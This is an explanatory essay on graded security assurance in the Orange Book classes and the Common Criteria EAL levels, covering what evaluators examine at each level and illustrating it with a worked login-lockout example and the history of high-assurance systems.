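# Graded assurance levels and how deeply evaluators must understand a design

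## What an assurance level grades

An assurance level is a grade for how thoroughly independent examiners have checked a product. Certification schemes use these grades for firewalls, smart cards, operating systems and flight software. Examiners may only test the finished product against its manual for a low grade, but for a high one they study the design, read source code and check mathematical proofs. Researchers have recently proposed similar levels for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Deep examination takes scarce experts and a lot of money, so a scheme's designers must decide how well examiners need to understand a product before they vouch for it, and which products are worth the effort.

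The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines *assurance* as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements. These grounds can include a vendor's unsupported claims or a buyer's years of trouble-free use. An older edition, the Common Criteria (2012), acknowledges such sources but relies on active investigation, in which experts examine the product and its documents.

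### Same features, different evidence

Suppose two vendors each sell a login server, a program that checks passwords for a company's other systems. Both servers lock an account after five failed logins and keep a log, and their data sheets match line for line. A laboratory bought the first vendor's server, typed five wrong passwords, saw the account lock and confirmed that the manual described this correctly. The second vendor gave the laboratory its design documents and source code, and the laboratory's engineers traced the failure counter through every routine that uses it.

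Suppose both servers have the same mistake. When a guess arrives, the server reads the counter, checks the password and then writes back the new count. An attacker who sends fifty guesses at once may get all fifty checked, because the server can read the counter for every guess before it has raised it for any of them. A tester who types wrong passwords one after another will never see this. An engineer who reads the three steps in the code has a good chance of seeing it, and the second vendor can then repair its server before it ships, though the two data sheets will still match.

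A product's ability to lock an account is a matter of *function*, and the laboratory's work on the lock is a matter of *assurance*. The Common Criteria lists requirements for each separately. Functional requirements describe what the product does, while assurance requirements describe how the developer builds and delivers it and what the examiners must do with the evidence. An early introduction to the Common Criteria, which followed the standard's second version in May 1998, presents the two as independent choices, so a buyer can specify the features and then pick a level for them. A very simple product can therefore hold a high grade, and an elaborate one can hold a low grade.

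### Who supplies what

The *developer* builds the product and supplies the manuals, design descriptions and test records that serve as evidence about it. The *evaluator*, typically an engineer at an independent laboratory, confirms that this evidence has the required content, then adds further tests and analysis. The evaluator submits a report giving a pass or fail verdict and the reasons for it to the *certification body*, which issues the certificate. TechTarget describes a successful evaluation as the basis for that certificate. The Common Criteria's nearest term for the certification body is "evaluation authority", the organisation that runs a scheme, sets its standards and monitors the quality of the laboratories' work.

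This effort is for the buyer. According to the Common Criteria, many owners of valuable data lack the knowledge or resources to judge a product's protections and do not want to take the developer's word for them. However, almost everything evaluators can learn about a product's internals comes from the developer, who wants the certificate. Evaluators compensate by running their own tests and by comparing the developer's documents with one another and with the product.

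### From the policy down to the source code

Those documents range from abstract to concrete. The *security policy* is the most abstract. For the login server, it might be one sentence: after five failed logins in a row, nobody can get into the account until an administrator unlocks it.

The *functional specification* describes the product's interfaces and what each one does, but not how it works inside. The login server might have a web form, a connection for a phone app and a console for administrators, and the specification would list the inputs and replies of each. An evaluator reading it may notice that the failure counter is missing from the entry for the phone connection.

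The *design description* explains what parts are inside the product, what each is for and how they interact. Here the parts could be a front end that receives guesses, a checker that compares passwords and a store that holds the counts. If four copies of the front end share one store, a careful reader will ask what happens when two copies read it at once.

The *implementation representation* is the least abstract description, and builders make the product from it with no further design decisions. For software it is the source code, and for hardware it may be a drawing. The evaluator can see the separate steps of reading, checking and writing only in this description.

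Evaluators also have to check correspondence, meaning that each description of the product agrees with the more abstract one above it. Otherwise the programmers might have ignored the design document, and a good one would then be of little use. The Common Criteria lists this check among its evaluation techniques, along with testing and checking proofs.

How deeply an evaluator can examine a design depends on access. With *black-box* access they see only inputs and outputs. With *grey-box* access they see some of the internals, such as the design description without the code. With *white-box* access they see everything. At the lowest of the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels in the Common Criteria (2022), which is close to black-box work, evaluators test the product as customers receive it, using the manuals and a specification of its interfaces, and can do so without the developer's help.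 But evaluators may examine only part of what they have access to, such as two thousand of a million lines of source code.

### One rule in three notations

Descriptions also differ in how strict their notation is. The 2017 edition of the Common Criteria distinguishes three kinds. An *informal* description uses natural language. A *semiformal* one uses a restricted language whose terms have defined meanings. A *formal* one also uses such a language, with meanings based on well-established mathematics.

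Written informally, the login rule is "The server locks an account after five failed logins." Anyone can read that, but two competent programmers could build different servers from it. Does a correct password reset the count, or does the server count every failure since the account opened? Can the owner still get into a locked account with the right password?

A table of states and events is a common semiformal answer:

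| State of the account | Event | New state | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, count 0 to 3 | Wrong password | Open, count one higher | Refuse |
| Open, count 4 | Wrong password | Locked | Refuse |
| Open, any count | Correct password | Open, count 0 | Accept |
| Locked | Any password | Locked | Refuse |
| Open or locked | Administrator unlocks | Open, count 0 | None |

The table settles all three questions, and a reader can check that no combination of state and event lacks a row.

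For a formal version, let f(a) be the failure count of account a, a whole number from 0 to 5, and let pw(a) be its correct password. Every count starts at 0. An attempt to log in to a with password p produces a new count f′(a) and a reply:

- if f(a) = 5, then f′(a) = 5 and the reply is "refuse";
- if f(a) < 5 and p = pw(a), then f′(a) = 0 and the reply is "accept";
- if f(a) < 5 and p ≠ pw(a), then f′(a) = f(a) + 1 and the reply is "refuse".

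For every other account b, f′(b) = f(b). An administrator's unlocking of a sets f(a) to 0.

This version allows a proof that once f(a) = 5, no sequence of login attempts, however long, gets into account a unless an administrator unlocks it. The server refuses any attempt on a under the first rule, so f(a) stays at 5, and an attempt on another account doesn't change f(a). So f(a) is still 5 when the next attempt arrives, and the same reasoning applies again. Five wrong guesses in a row, with no unlocking in between, are also always enough to lock an account, because each wrong guess on an open account adds one to its count.

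The proof assumes that each attempt is a single step that nothing can interrupt, but the faulty servers split it into three, so they let fifty guesses through even though the theorem is true. Somebody also has to connect the mathematics to the code, and the Common Criteria uses different verbs for how rigorously they do it. *Tracing* one description to another requires an informal check with minimal rigour, *demonstrating* a conclusion requires an analysis that falls short of proof, and *proving* a correspondence requires formal mathematical analysis.

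The other limit is that the rule itself may be poor. A correct password resets the count, so an attacker who makes four guesses after each of the owner's daily logins never locks the account and gets 1,460 guesses a year. The Common Criteria distinguishes correctness from sufficiency. Controls are correct if they do what their developer claims, and sufficient if doing so would counter the threats. Even a perfect proof that the product follows the lockout rule would establish only correctness.

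### Scope, depth and rigour

Evaluators who want more evidence can extend their work in three directions, to which the Common Criteria gives the names *scope*, *depth* and *rigour*.

Scope is how much of the product the evaluators examine. They might look at the password checker alone, or add the administrators' console and the log. The *target of evaluation*, which is the product or the part of it that the certificate covers, sets the outer limit. The Common Criteria lets a target be anything from one component to a set of products, and warns against presenting the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. Evaluators assume that everything outside the target works properly. If the login server keeps its counts in a database outside the target, they don't have to check that the database preserves them.

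An assurance level combines scope, depth and rigour in a single number. Scope is how much of the product evaluators examine. Depth is how close they get to the implementation, from the interfaces through the internal parts to the code. Rigour is how strict the notation and the argument are. An evaluator can read every line of a program but write only informal notes, which gives broad scope and great depth with little rigour. A mathematician can prove a theorem about a one-page policy without opening the code. The single number is convenient for buyers, but they can't tell from it whether the step from one level to the next came from examining more of the product, more detail or stricter argument.

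The Common Criteria bases its scale on the philosophy that greater evaluation effort brings greater assurance, and aims for the minimum effort that gives the level needed. But effort can go to the wrong place. An evaluator who spends a month reconciling documents and never asks about simultaneous guesses will miss the flaw. The newest edition of the catalogue of assurance requirements, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), still has a clause on the scale. The main changes it lists are some revised terminology and one developer action that had been missing.

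### Choosing a level

In computer security, people usually choose a level by considering the value of the assets and the strength of the likely attackers. Reading a login server's source code is much easier to justify if the server protects a bank's payments than if it protects a canteen menu. Attackers are rated by *attack potential*, the effort needed to exploit a weakness, which depends on factors such as expertise, resources, motivation and the time available. The expected attacker also affects which weaknesses evaluators accept. In the Common Criteria, a *residual vulnerability* is a real weakness that only an attacker stronger than expected could exploit.

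Where accidents are the main worry, the choice of level depends on how bad a failure would be. Aircraft software, for example, gets its level from the effect a malfunction would have on the aircraft and the people aboard. The two methods can give very different levels for the same product. A hospital drug pump with no network connection may not interest any attacker, but an arithmetic error in it could kill a patient.

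The levels in the Common Criteria balance assurance against the cost and feasibility of getting it, and the lowest is for cases where people do not regard the threats as serious. These are judgements about a product's expected use, which can change. If a company uses a server for its canteen menu and later uses it for payroll as well, the certificate stays the same.

### Why a level does not measure security

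An assurance level records how people examined a product and does not measure how secure or safe the product is. The Common Criteria claims only that a product meeting its assurance requirements is less likely to contain weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and it gives no figure for "less likely". An uncertified server written by good programmers may have fewer flaws than a certified one. A buyer comparing two products knows that evaluators looked harder at the one with the higher level, but has to guess how much that reduced its flaws.

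Flaws can also come from outside the design and code that an evaluation examines. The Common Criteria traces vulnerabilities to requirements, development and operation. A product may have every function its requirements call for and still be unfit because the requirements left something out. It may also follow a correct specification and become vulnerable through careless operation. The Common Criteria therefore advises buyers to find out which properties and methods an evaluation covered before they rely on it. For example, a login server with a high grade for its lockout rule may still send a new password to anyone who asks, if the evaluation did not cover password recovery.

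## The Orange Book classes and the rule that tied them to risk

The US Department of Defense set the precedent for government evaluation of commercial computer products with its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book after its cover. The department published the criteria in August 1983 and made them mandatory for all its components in December 1985. They sort computer systems, mainly operating systems, into seven classes. Under a companion rule from June 1985, the class a system needs depends on how the secrecy of its data compares with the clearances of its users.

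### A guard small enough to check in full

Military computers once ran one job after another in locked vaults. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use the same machine at once from terminals in other rooms, so one user's program might sit in memory beside another user's secrets. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of military computer security, describes how badly the operating systems of the time kept these users apart. "Tiger teams" assigned to attack the government's own systems always seemed to get through. Patching the holes was expensive and did not keep the next team out.

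In 1972 Roger Schell, then an Air Force major, commissioned a panel under the consultant James Anderson to propose a remedy. The panel's report took up Schell's idea of a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the requesting program may do. Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's writers, quotes the report's three requirements in his memoir, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* The mechanism must be tamper-proof, programs must always go through it, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

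An attacker who can alter the monitor can switch off its checks. Any programs allowed to bypass it become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. The monitor must also be small enough for evaluators to understand all of it. Otherwise they can't know that it handles every request correctly, and the report concluded that there would then be no basis for certifying the system.

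Schell called a working version of the monitor a *security kernel*. It sits beneath the rest of the operating system, so that mistakes or even an enemy's code there do not endanger secrets. An early demonstration kernel from the Mitre Corporation, a government-funded research centre, had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

Evaluators also need something to check a kernel against. At Mitre, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model of military secrecy with two main rules. A program may not read data above its clearance, and while it is reading data at one level, it may not write to anything at a lower level. The second rule stops the *Trojan horse*, a program that does its advertised job while secretly copying, say, Top Secret text into an unclassified file. Schell argued that evaluators with a model would only have to verify that the kernel followed it, instead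 of trying to imagine every possible attack.

Kernels grew, though. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), the first system to earn the top class, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines and about 10,000 more lines of trusted code outside it. The requirement changed too. The first draft of the Orange Book, in May 1982, called for a mechanism "of sufficiently simple organization and complexity". Schaefer explains that the drafters had learned that small code isn't always simple. When some companies limited the length of a module, their programmers complied by ending a module mid-task and calling another to continue.

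The Orange Book uses the term *trusted computing base* for all the hardware and software on which enforcement of the security policy depends. Schaefer considers the term vague and thinks the field gave up the Anderson panel's demand for simplicity by adopting it.

### From testing to reading the code

From lowest to highest, the classes are D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1, an order that one of the drafters patterned on bond ratings. According to the Department of Defense (1985), confidence in the lower classes comes mostly from testing, and in the higher ones from increasingly rigorous analysis of the design. From C1 upwards, each class keeps or strengthens the requirements of the class below. Class D is for systems that were evaluated but failed to meet the requirements of any other class.

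Class C1 suits people who cooperate and work with data of the same sensitivity. The system asks for a password and lets users decide who may share their files. Evaluators test that the security features work as described in the manuals and that there is no obvious way around them. The developer describes its "philosophy of protection", how the trusted computing base carries it out, and the interfaces between any separate modules. Evaluators therefore learn what the features should do and roughly how the developer thinks about security, but the class does not require them to read the code.

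Class C2 makes each user accountable for their actions. The system logs events such as logins and file openings, links each one to a single user, and ensures that storage holds none of the previous user's data before someone else gets it. Evaluators must also search for obvious flaws that would expose the log or the passwords. They receive the same design documents as at C1.

The evaluator's task changes a great deal at B1. The system attaches sensitivity labels to programs and files and enforces the rules against reading up and writing down, regardless of what a file's owner wants. The standard calls for a team who "thoroughly understand the specific implementation" to analyse the design documents, source code and machine code. The team looks for any flaw that would let an outsider read, change or delete protected data, or stop the system from responding to other users. The developer must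 remove or neutralise every flaw the team finds, and the team then tests again. The developer also supplies a security policy model, which may be informal.

A C2 evaluation could well have missed the login server's flaw with simultaneous guesses, but B1 evaluators read the code. Even so, Lipner reports in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the people running the scheme called B1 "training wheels", because they expected vendors to move on quickly to B2 and above.

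At B2 the policy model must be formal, and the mandatory rules extend to every program, file and device. The developer must separate the parts of the trusted computing base that are critical to protection from those that aren't, so that evaluators can review the system more completely. The developer must also consider *covert channels*, which are ways of passing information that the model leaves out. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a Top Secret program and an uncleared one that can both open the same unclassified file, on a system that doesn't let a program write to a file while another is reading it. The Top Secret program can't write to the file, but it can either read it or not. The uncleared program keeps trying to write. Each refusal can stand for a one and each success for a zero, so the secret leaks out one digit at a time.

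The model's rules don't forbid covert channels, and one can exist even when every part of the system meets its specification. To find one, evaluators have to understand the side effects of shared resources. Developers in the 1970s found that they couldn't remove every covert channel without badly slowing the machine for legitimate users, so they tried to make the channels slow enough to tolerate.

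### B3, A1 and the proof of a design

Schaefer says that the drafters wanted B3 systems to have a security kernel in the full sense of the Anderson report, but they did not require one by name because the idea was controversial. Their 1982 draft required developers to identify all the security-relevant code, separate it from everything else, and give evidence that the result met the requirements for a reference monitor. The final version also requires "a convincing argument" that the specification of the trusted computing base agrees with the formal model. The evaluator has to follow an argument about the whole design, made mostly in words, and judge whether it is convincing.

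B3 also adds features, such as lists of people who may not open a particular file. A1 was meant to add none. As Schaefer tells it, formal specification and formal analysis of covert channels were to be the only changes from B3, so a user sitting at the two systems would see no difference. From his account and MacKenzie and Pottinger's, design verification at A1 required:

- a formal model of the security policy;
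- a formal top-level specification, which describes mathematically what the trusted computing base does at its interface;
- a demonstration that the specification is consistent with the model, using both formal and informal techniques and an automated verification tool that the evaluators' organisation had endorsed;
- a formal analysis of the design for covert channels;
- further evidence, apart from the proofs, that the system met the requirements for a reference monitor.

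Like the lockout theorem, these proofs cover only the design. A1 evaluators could know that the specification obeyed the policy, but they still relied on testing, reading and informal argument to assess the code.

The drafters had planned another class, A2 ("Verified Implementation"), which would have required proof down to the source code. It stayed in the drafts until January 1983. Schaefer says they removed it because nobody could yet meet it, and because they would have to redefine it if code proof ever became practical. They replaced it with a page headed "Beyond Class A1".

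MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that there were probably fewer than 200 such people. At that rate, one specialist would have needed between seven and twenty years to verify SCOMP's 10,000-line kernel alone. Researchers later proved small kernels correct down to the code, but vendors in 1983 couldn't plan products around that possibility.

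Some experts thought that A1 without code proof was worse than useless. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built one of the leading automated theorem provers, complained in 1985 of a "travesty of mathematical proof". They particularly distrusted products in which one team wrote the code while another independently wrote the specification and checked that for security. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended design proof. He argued that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that vendors changed their systems faster than anybody could prove them. He thought the purpose of design proof was to find flaws in the design.

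The experience of one contractor, the System Development Corporation, gives some support to both sides. On its early projects the mathematicians and the programmers worked separately. The programmers finished the code first, and the mathematicians then derived their specification from it. A proof about such a specification is little evidence that the design was sound to begin with. On a later project called Blacker, a set of devices to secure a military network, the company taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians check the design documents and the code, and they found problems early. Some of the benefit evidently came from skilled people reading the code closely, and the proofs gave them a reason and the background to do so. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

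### The risk index

The National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, ran the evaluations. The rule for choosing a class appears in the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), which the Center issued under its earlier name. Its formula is a subtraction:

Risk index = rating of the most sensitive data − rating of the least cleared user

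Unclassified data rates 0, sensitive unclassified data such as financial records 1, Confidential 2, Secret 3 and Top Secret 5. Data in a restricted category, which only people with a special authorisation may see, rates higher, up to 7. The rating jumps from 3 to 5 because, by official definition, the loss of Secret data causes serious damage to national security and the loss of Top Secret data causes exceptionally grave damage. Users rate 0 if they have no clearance, 1 if they may see sensitive unclassified data, 2 if they have a Confidential clearance, 3 if they have a Secret clearance and higher if they have a Top Secret clearance. People who only receive printouts also count as users, unless a responsible person reliably reviews what they are sent.

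Suppose a system holds Top Secret data without categories, rated 5. The least cleared user then determines the class:

| Least cleared user | User rating | Risk index | Class in an open environment | Class in a closed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret clearance | 3 | 2 | B2 | B2 |
| Confidential clearance | 2 | 3 | B3 | B2 |
| Authorised for sensitive unclassified data | 1 | 4 | A1 | B3 |
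| No clearance | 0 | 5 | Beyond current technology | Beyond current technology |

An environment is closed if the application developers hold sufficient clearances and the organisation controls changes well enough to keep malicious code out. If either condition fails, it is open. For Top Secret data, the developers need at least Secret clearance. Applications here include the parts of the operating system that don't enforce the security policy.

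The reasoning seems to be that people who have passed a background check are less likely to plant a Trojan horse. At a risk index of 4, the rule therefore explicitly allows vetted application programmers and controls on their changes in place of the formal proofs that separate A1 from B3.

The Center named no class for an index of 5 or more. It advised adding physical, personnel or administrative safeguards, since no evaluation it could offer would be enough. A system whose users are all fully cleared has an index of 0 and needs only C2 if the data is sensitive.

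Two Air Force cases from around 1970 show how the rule works. Lipner describes a data centre in the Pentagon where programmers with Secret clearances wrote models for analysts to run on Top Secret data. If that data had no special categories, the index is 2, which requires class B2. The centre bought a strengthened version of the Multics operating system, which was the drafters' example of a B2 system. The Military Airlift Command wanted to handle an occasional classified mission on a computer whose users included people with no clearance. If the classified data was Secret, the index would be 3, which requires class B3 in an open environment.

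The subtraction is a crude measure of risk. A system with Secret data and uncleared users gets the same index, 3, and the same class as one with Top Secret data and users cleared for Confidential, though the worst leak from the second would do far more damage. The formula ignores how many users there are and how capable an attacker might be. The Center made exceptions for some cases. For example, an index of 1 normally calls for B1, but it calls for B2 if the data is classified and some users lack even a Confidential clearance. The Center also allowed a higher class where local conditions added risk.

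Buyers didn't always follow the rule. Schaefer recalls many contracts that specified A1 for systems where nearly everybody was cleared for nearly everything and B1 would have been enough. At least one demanded A2, a class that didn't exist, so that the product wouldn't become obsolete. By contrast, when the Air Force asked for a B2 system, a procurement officer refused to allow the requirement because Multics was the only B2 system on the market and the contract would have been anticompetitive.

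### Few buyers above B1

Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998: one at C1, 32 at C2, 28 at B1, 6 at B2, 5 at B3 and 4 at A1. Some were of new versions of products that had passed before, so there were fewer than 76 distinct products. By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems to have completed an evaluation at B2 or above.

Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system that year. Its engineers had worked on a security kernel for its VAX machines since the early 1980s, using a development computer in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 statements. The team believed it could earn an A1 rating, and outside customers had tested it successfully. Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that cancelling it made more sense than selling it at a loss. By then the hardware it ran on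 was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines, the system couldn't connect to an Ethernet network, and customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have hampered sales even to close allies.

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5 per cent more of the market than B3, so Honeywell dropped the formal work. Systems in the two classes were meant to do the same things for the user, so A1 offered buyers only greater confidence, which few would pay for.

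MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building and evaluating a high-class product took years, so it was expensive and already dated when it went on sale. Government buyers then waived their requirements and bought something cheaper and newer, which kept the market small and prices high. Private companies didn't make up for the lost demand. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their records than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances that the labels in classes B and A could enforce.

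Some of the fault lay with the features, not the evaluations. Lipner cites a Navy experiment in which a message system that followed the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the case for the model. Because the Orange Book tied features to assurance, a buyer who wanted a deep examination also had to take the military labels. European governments' schemes separated features from assurance, and the Common Criteria followed them. Schell had argued for the fixed classes because procurement officers were experts in buying and couldn't be expected to compare technical designs. Schaefer still agrees with him.

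### Why C2 evaluators wanted design documents

The government then set a lower target. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner considers the policy a success because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial system that had not been evaluated. But a rating could apply to a narrow configuration. In 1996, Windows NT's C2 rating covered only machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled.

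Evaluating a C2 product was supposed to require little understanding of its internals. By the mid-1980s, however, evaluators were insisting on design documentation for C2 and B1 systems well beyond what the Orange Book listed. They argued that without it they couldn't understand a system well enough to judge whether it met the requirements, even though at C2 they only had to establish that some fairly ordinary features worked and had no obvious holes.

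Vendors responded by hiring people to write the documents. According to Lipner, the documents served to satisfy the evaluators, and the vendors' own developers didn't work from them. An evaluator who reads a description written afterwards learns how the writer understood the product, which may differ from how it works.

Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the requirements meant. The drafters had used IBM's RACF, an add-on for its mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, yet in 1984 it received only C1. Lipner remembers the disagreement as being about clearing reused storage, which IBM thought would slow the machine down. Schaefer says IBM wanted customers to be able to turn off the audit log. In 1988 a contributor to the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

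The Center tried to settle such questions with formal interpretations, which could take from weeks to years. The interpretations tended to add requirements, and people called this criteria creep. Many evaluators were recent graduates, and vendors complained that they knew less than the engineers whose work they judged.

### Two verdicts from people who were there

Lipner sat on the Anderson panel and reviewed the Orange Book before he cancelled Digital's kernel. He credits the scheme with making vendors take security more seriously, and notes that C2's features are now common, though vendors might have added them anyway. He also thinks it led researchers and vendors into unproductive work, including formal models of mandatory security and excessive documentation. Overall, he writes, "the negatives appear to outweigh the positives".

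Schaefer, who was the Center's chief scientist, thinks the criteria were needed and blames the way the Center applied them. The writers left terms undefined, experienced evaluators were scarce, and the slow, cautious process drove vendors away. He regrets that commercial systems with the protection of a B2 Multics have almost disappeared. But he admits he couldn't persuade the Center's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on its list of evaluated systems.

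Their explanations are compatible, since slow evaluation shrinks an already small market. But Honeywell's estimate of 5 per cent and Digital's cancellation suggest that faster evaluators alone wouldn't have saved A1.

It is unclear whether the deeper examinations produced safer systems. Lipner points out that when people began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others, which contributed to a later loss of faith in Common Criteria evaluations. But most of the commercial systems under attack would have had a C2-style evaluation or none. Schaefer maintains that the architecture of B2 and higher systems stops large classes of attack, but he gives no record of attacks by class, and with so few such systems in use there can't have been much to record. He also notes that the labels don't stop a malicious program from copying files between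 users who work at the same level, so even an A1 system could leak data that way.

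## The seven Common Criteria levels and what evaluators must read at each

Unlike the Orange Book, the Common Criteria grades only assurance, on seven Evaluation Assurance Levels from EAL1 to EAL7. A developer could submit the login server's account lockout for evaluation at any level. Below EAL5, the developer would only supply more evidence about the lockout, without changing it. From EAL5, the developer might have to rewrite it, because the standard starts to set rules for how the code is organised.

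The developer begins with a *security target*, a document that identifies the target of evaluation, lists its security requirements and states the assurance level. The Common Criteria's catalogue of features has a ready-made requirement for lockouts, called authentication failure handling. It leaves blanks for the number of failures and for what the product does next. For the login server, the developer fills in five failures in a row and a lock that only an administrator can lift.

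### How components make up a level

The assurance requirements, which the standard calls *components*, come from a separate catalogue that gives each one a code. ADV_TDS.3, for instance, is in the development class (ADV) and the family for the design of the target (TDS). It is the third of six components in that family, each stricter than the one before. A component consists of actions for the developer, rules about what the evidence must contain, and actions for the evaluator. A level must include all of a component or none of it.

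Each level includes at most one component from any family and must include everything its components depend on. The component on source code, for example, depends on a description of the individual modules, because the evaluator needs something detailed to compare the code with. EAL1 has 13 components, EAL4 has 24 and EAL7 has 26, so the levels above EAL4 add few new kinds of evidence and mostly replace components with stricter ones from the same family.

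In the Common Criteria, the families that bear most directly on understanding a product have these components at each level:

| Family | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification (FSP) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Security architecture (ARC) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design (TDS) | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Implementation (IMP) | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
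| Internal structure (INT) | – | – | – | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Formal policy model (SPM) | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Depth of testing (DPT) | – | – | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Development tools (TAT) | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerability analysis (VAN) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A dash means the level has no requirement in that family. The numbers rank components only within a family, so a 5 for the functional specification can't be compared with a 5 for vulnerability analysis. The catalogue also has components that no level uses, such as INT.1, which concerns the structure of only a subset of the product.

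These requirements apply to the product's *security functionality*, which is every part of the target that its security requirements depend on. The term is close to the Orange Book's trusted computing base. Developers sort these parts into those that enforce a requirement, those that support the enforcement and those that only must not interfere with it. In the login server, the password checker enforces the lockout, and a developer might class the store that holds the counts as merely supporting it. The lower levels allow short descriptions of everything that doesn't enforce a requirement, so a developer can keep a part from being examined closely by putting it in the wrong category. Evaluators therefore have to check the sorting as well.

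### What evaluators do with the evidence

Evaluators follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a 471-page manual from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB), which maintains the standard for the governments that use it. For nearly every component, the manual divides the evaluator's job into small steps called *work units*.

Most work units tell the evaluator either to "check" something or to "examine" it. Checking is a simple comparison that takes no expertise, while examining is analysis that draws on the evaluator's skill. For example, an evaluator might check that the functional specification links the lockout requirement to an interface, and then examine whether the description of that interface is accurate. The evaluator records a pass, fail or inconclusive verdict on each requirement, and the product passes only if every verdict is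 a pass.

At all seven levels, the standard lists documents for the evaluator to study "to understand the security behaviour". At EAL1 these are the manuals and a description of the interfaces, and by EAL7 they include the design and a structured presentation of the implementation. The evaluator gives verdicts on the evidence, but no separate verdict on whether they have understood the product.

### EAL1 to EAL3: from the manual to the main parts

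At EAL1 the evaluator works from the product, its manuals and a basic functional specification. The specification must give the purpose, method of use and parameters of each interface that enforces or supports a requirement. The evaluator determines whether the specification accounts for the requirements completely and accurately. For the lockout, the evaluator looks for every interface that accepts a password, such as the web form and the phone connection, and checks whether failures there count towards the limit of five. The evaluator then locks an account, searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests any that might apply.

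Even the security target can be shorter at EAL1. The developer may just list the requirements, whereas from EAL2 they must derive them from the threats. So at EAL1 nobody has to ask, for example, whether locking after five failures helps against an attacker who makes four guesses after each of the owner's logins. The standard keeps the outlay for EAL1 minimal. It suggests the level for cases where the threats aren't serious, and for organisations that want independent support for a claim that they took due care with personal data.

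EAL2 requires the developer to give evaluators design information and test results. The developer describes the main parts of the login server (the front end, the checker and the store) and summarises what the enforcing ones do. The evaluator repeats a sample of the developer's tests and adds new ones. The developer also writes a security architecture description, which explains how the product protects itself from tampering and why nobody can bypass its security features. For the lockout, the evaluator has to determine whether a guess can reach the checker without the count going up, and whether an ordinary user can change a count in the store.

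An evaluator at EAL2 would learn that several copies of the front end share one store, but would have to try fifty guesses at once to find out whether that matters. The standard recommends this level for developers who don't want to do more than good commercial practice already involves, for older products whose complete development records are no longer readily available, and for cases where evaluators have limited access to the developer.

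At EAL3 the developer describes how all the main parts interact and shows that the tests cover every interface. The tests must also show that the internal parts behave as the design describes. A test for the lockout might record what the checker sends to the store after each wrong guess, as well as whether the fifth locks the account. The developer must also have controls against tampering during development, to keep anyone from slipping altered code into the product. According to the standard, a conscientious developer can reach EAL3 without substantially changing practices that are already sound.

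### EAL4: the source code

The functional specification at EAL4 covers everything each interface does, including actions unrelated to security. The design description goes down to individual *modules*. For the lockout, it might name one module that finds the account, another that compares the passwords and a third that updates the count, and explain what they pass to one another.

The developer also makes available the source code for all of the security functionality. The evaluator checks that the code is detailed enough to build the product without further design decisions, and that it is in the form the programmers themselves use, not a copy tidied for the laboratory. The evaluator then picks a sample of the code and checks whether the design description matches it.

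If the sample includes the module that updates the count, the evaluator will see that the server handles a guess in three separate steps. But if the design description lists the same three steps in the same order, the code matches the design even though the lockout is broken. The evaluator would record a pass for the correspondence and would have to notice separately that the design itself is wrong.

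The vulnerability analysis gives the evaluator another chance to notice. At EAL2 and EAL3 the evaluator works from the manuals, specification and design, and from EAL4 also uses the code. An evaluator who thinks of racing the counter can then settle the question in minutes by reading the relevant lines, but one who doesn't could complete EAL4 with a sample from elsewhere in the server and never read them.

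The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line. Its requirements are rigorous, but developers can meet them with good commercial practice and without much specialist knowledge. The limit probably falls at EAL4 because, up to that level, a company can write the missing documents about code it has already shipped.

### EAL5: a structure that evaluators can follow

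At EAL5 the developer writes the functional specification and much of the design in semiformal notation. A table of states and events, like the one for the login server, would work for the lockout. The specification must also account for error messages that don't result from anybody using an interface. For example, if a background process reports that it can't reach the store, the evaluator can ask what the checker does with guesses that arrive in the meantime. If it treats a missing count as zero, an attacker who can make the store fail gets unlimited guesses.

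The developer now has to test every module. The source code component is the same as at EAL4, so evaluators still compare only a sample of the code with the design.

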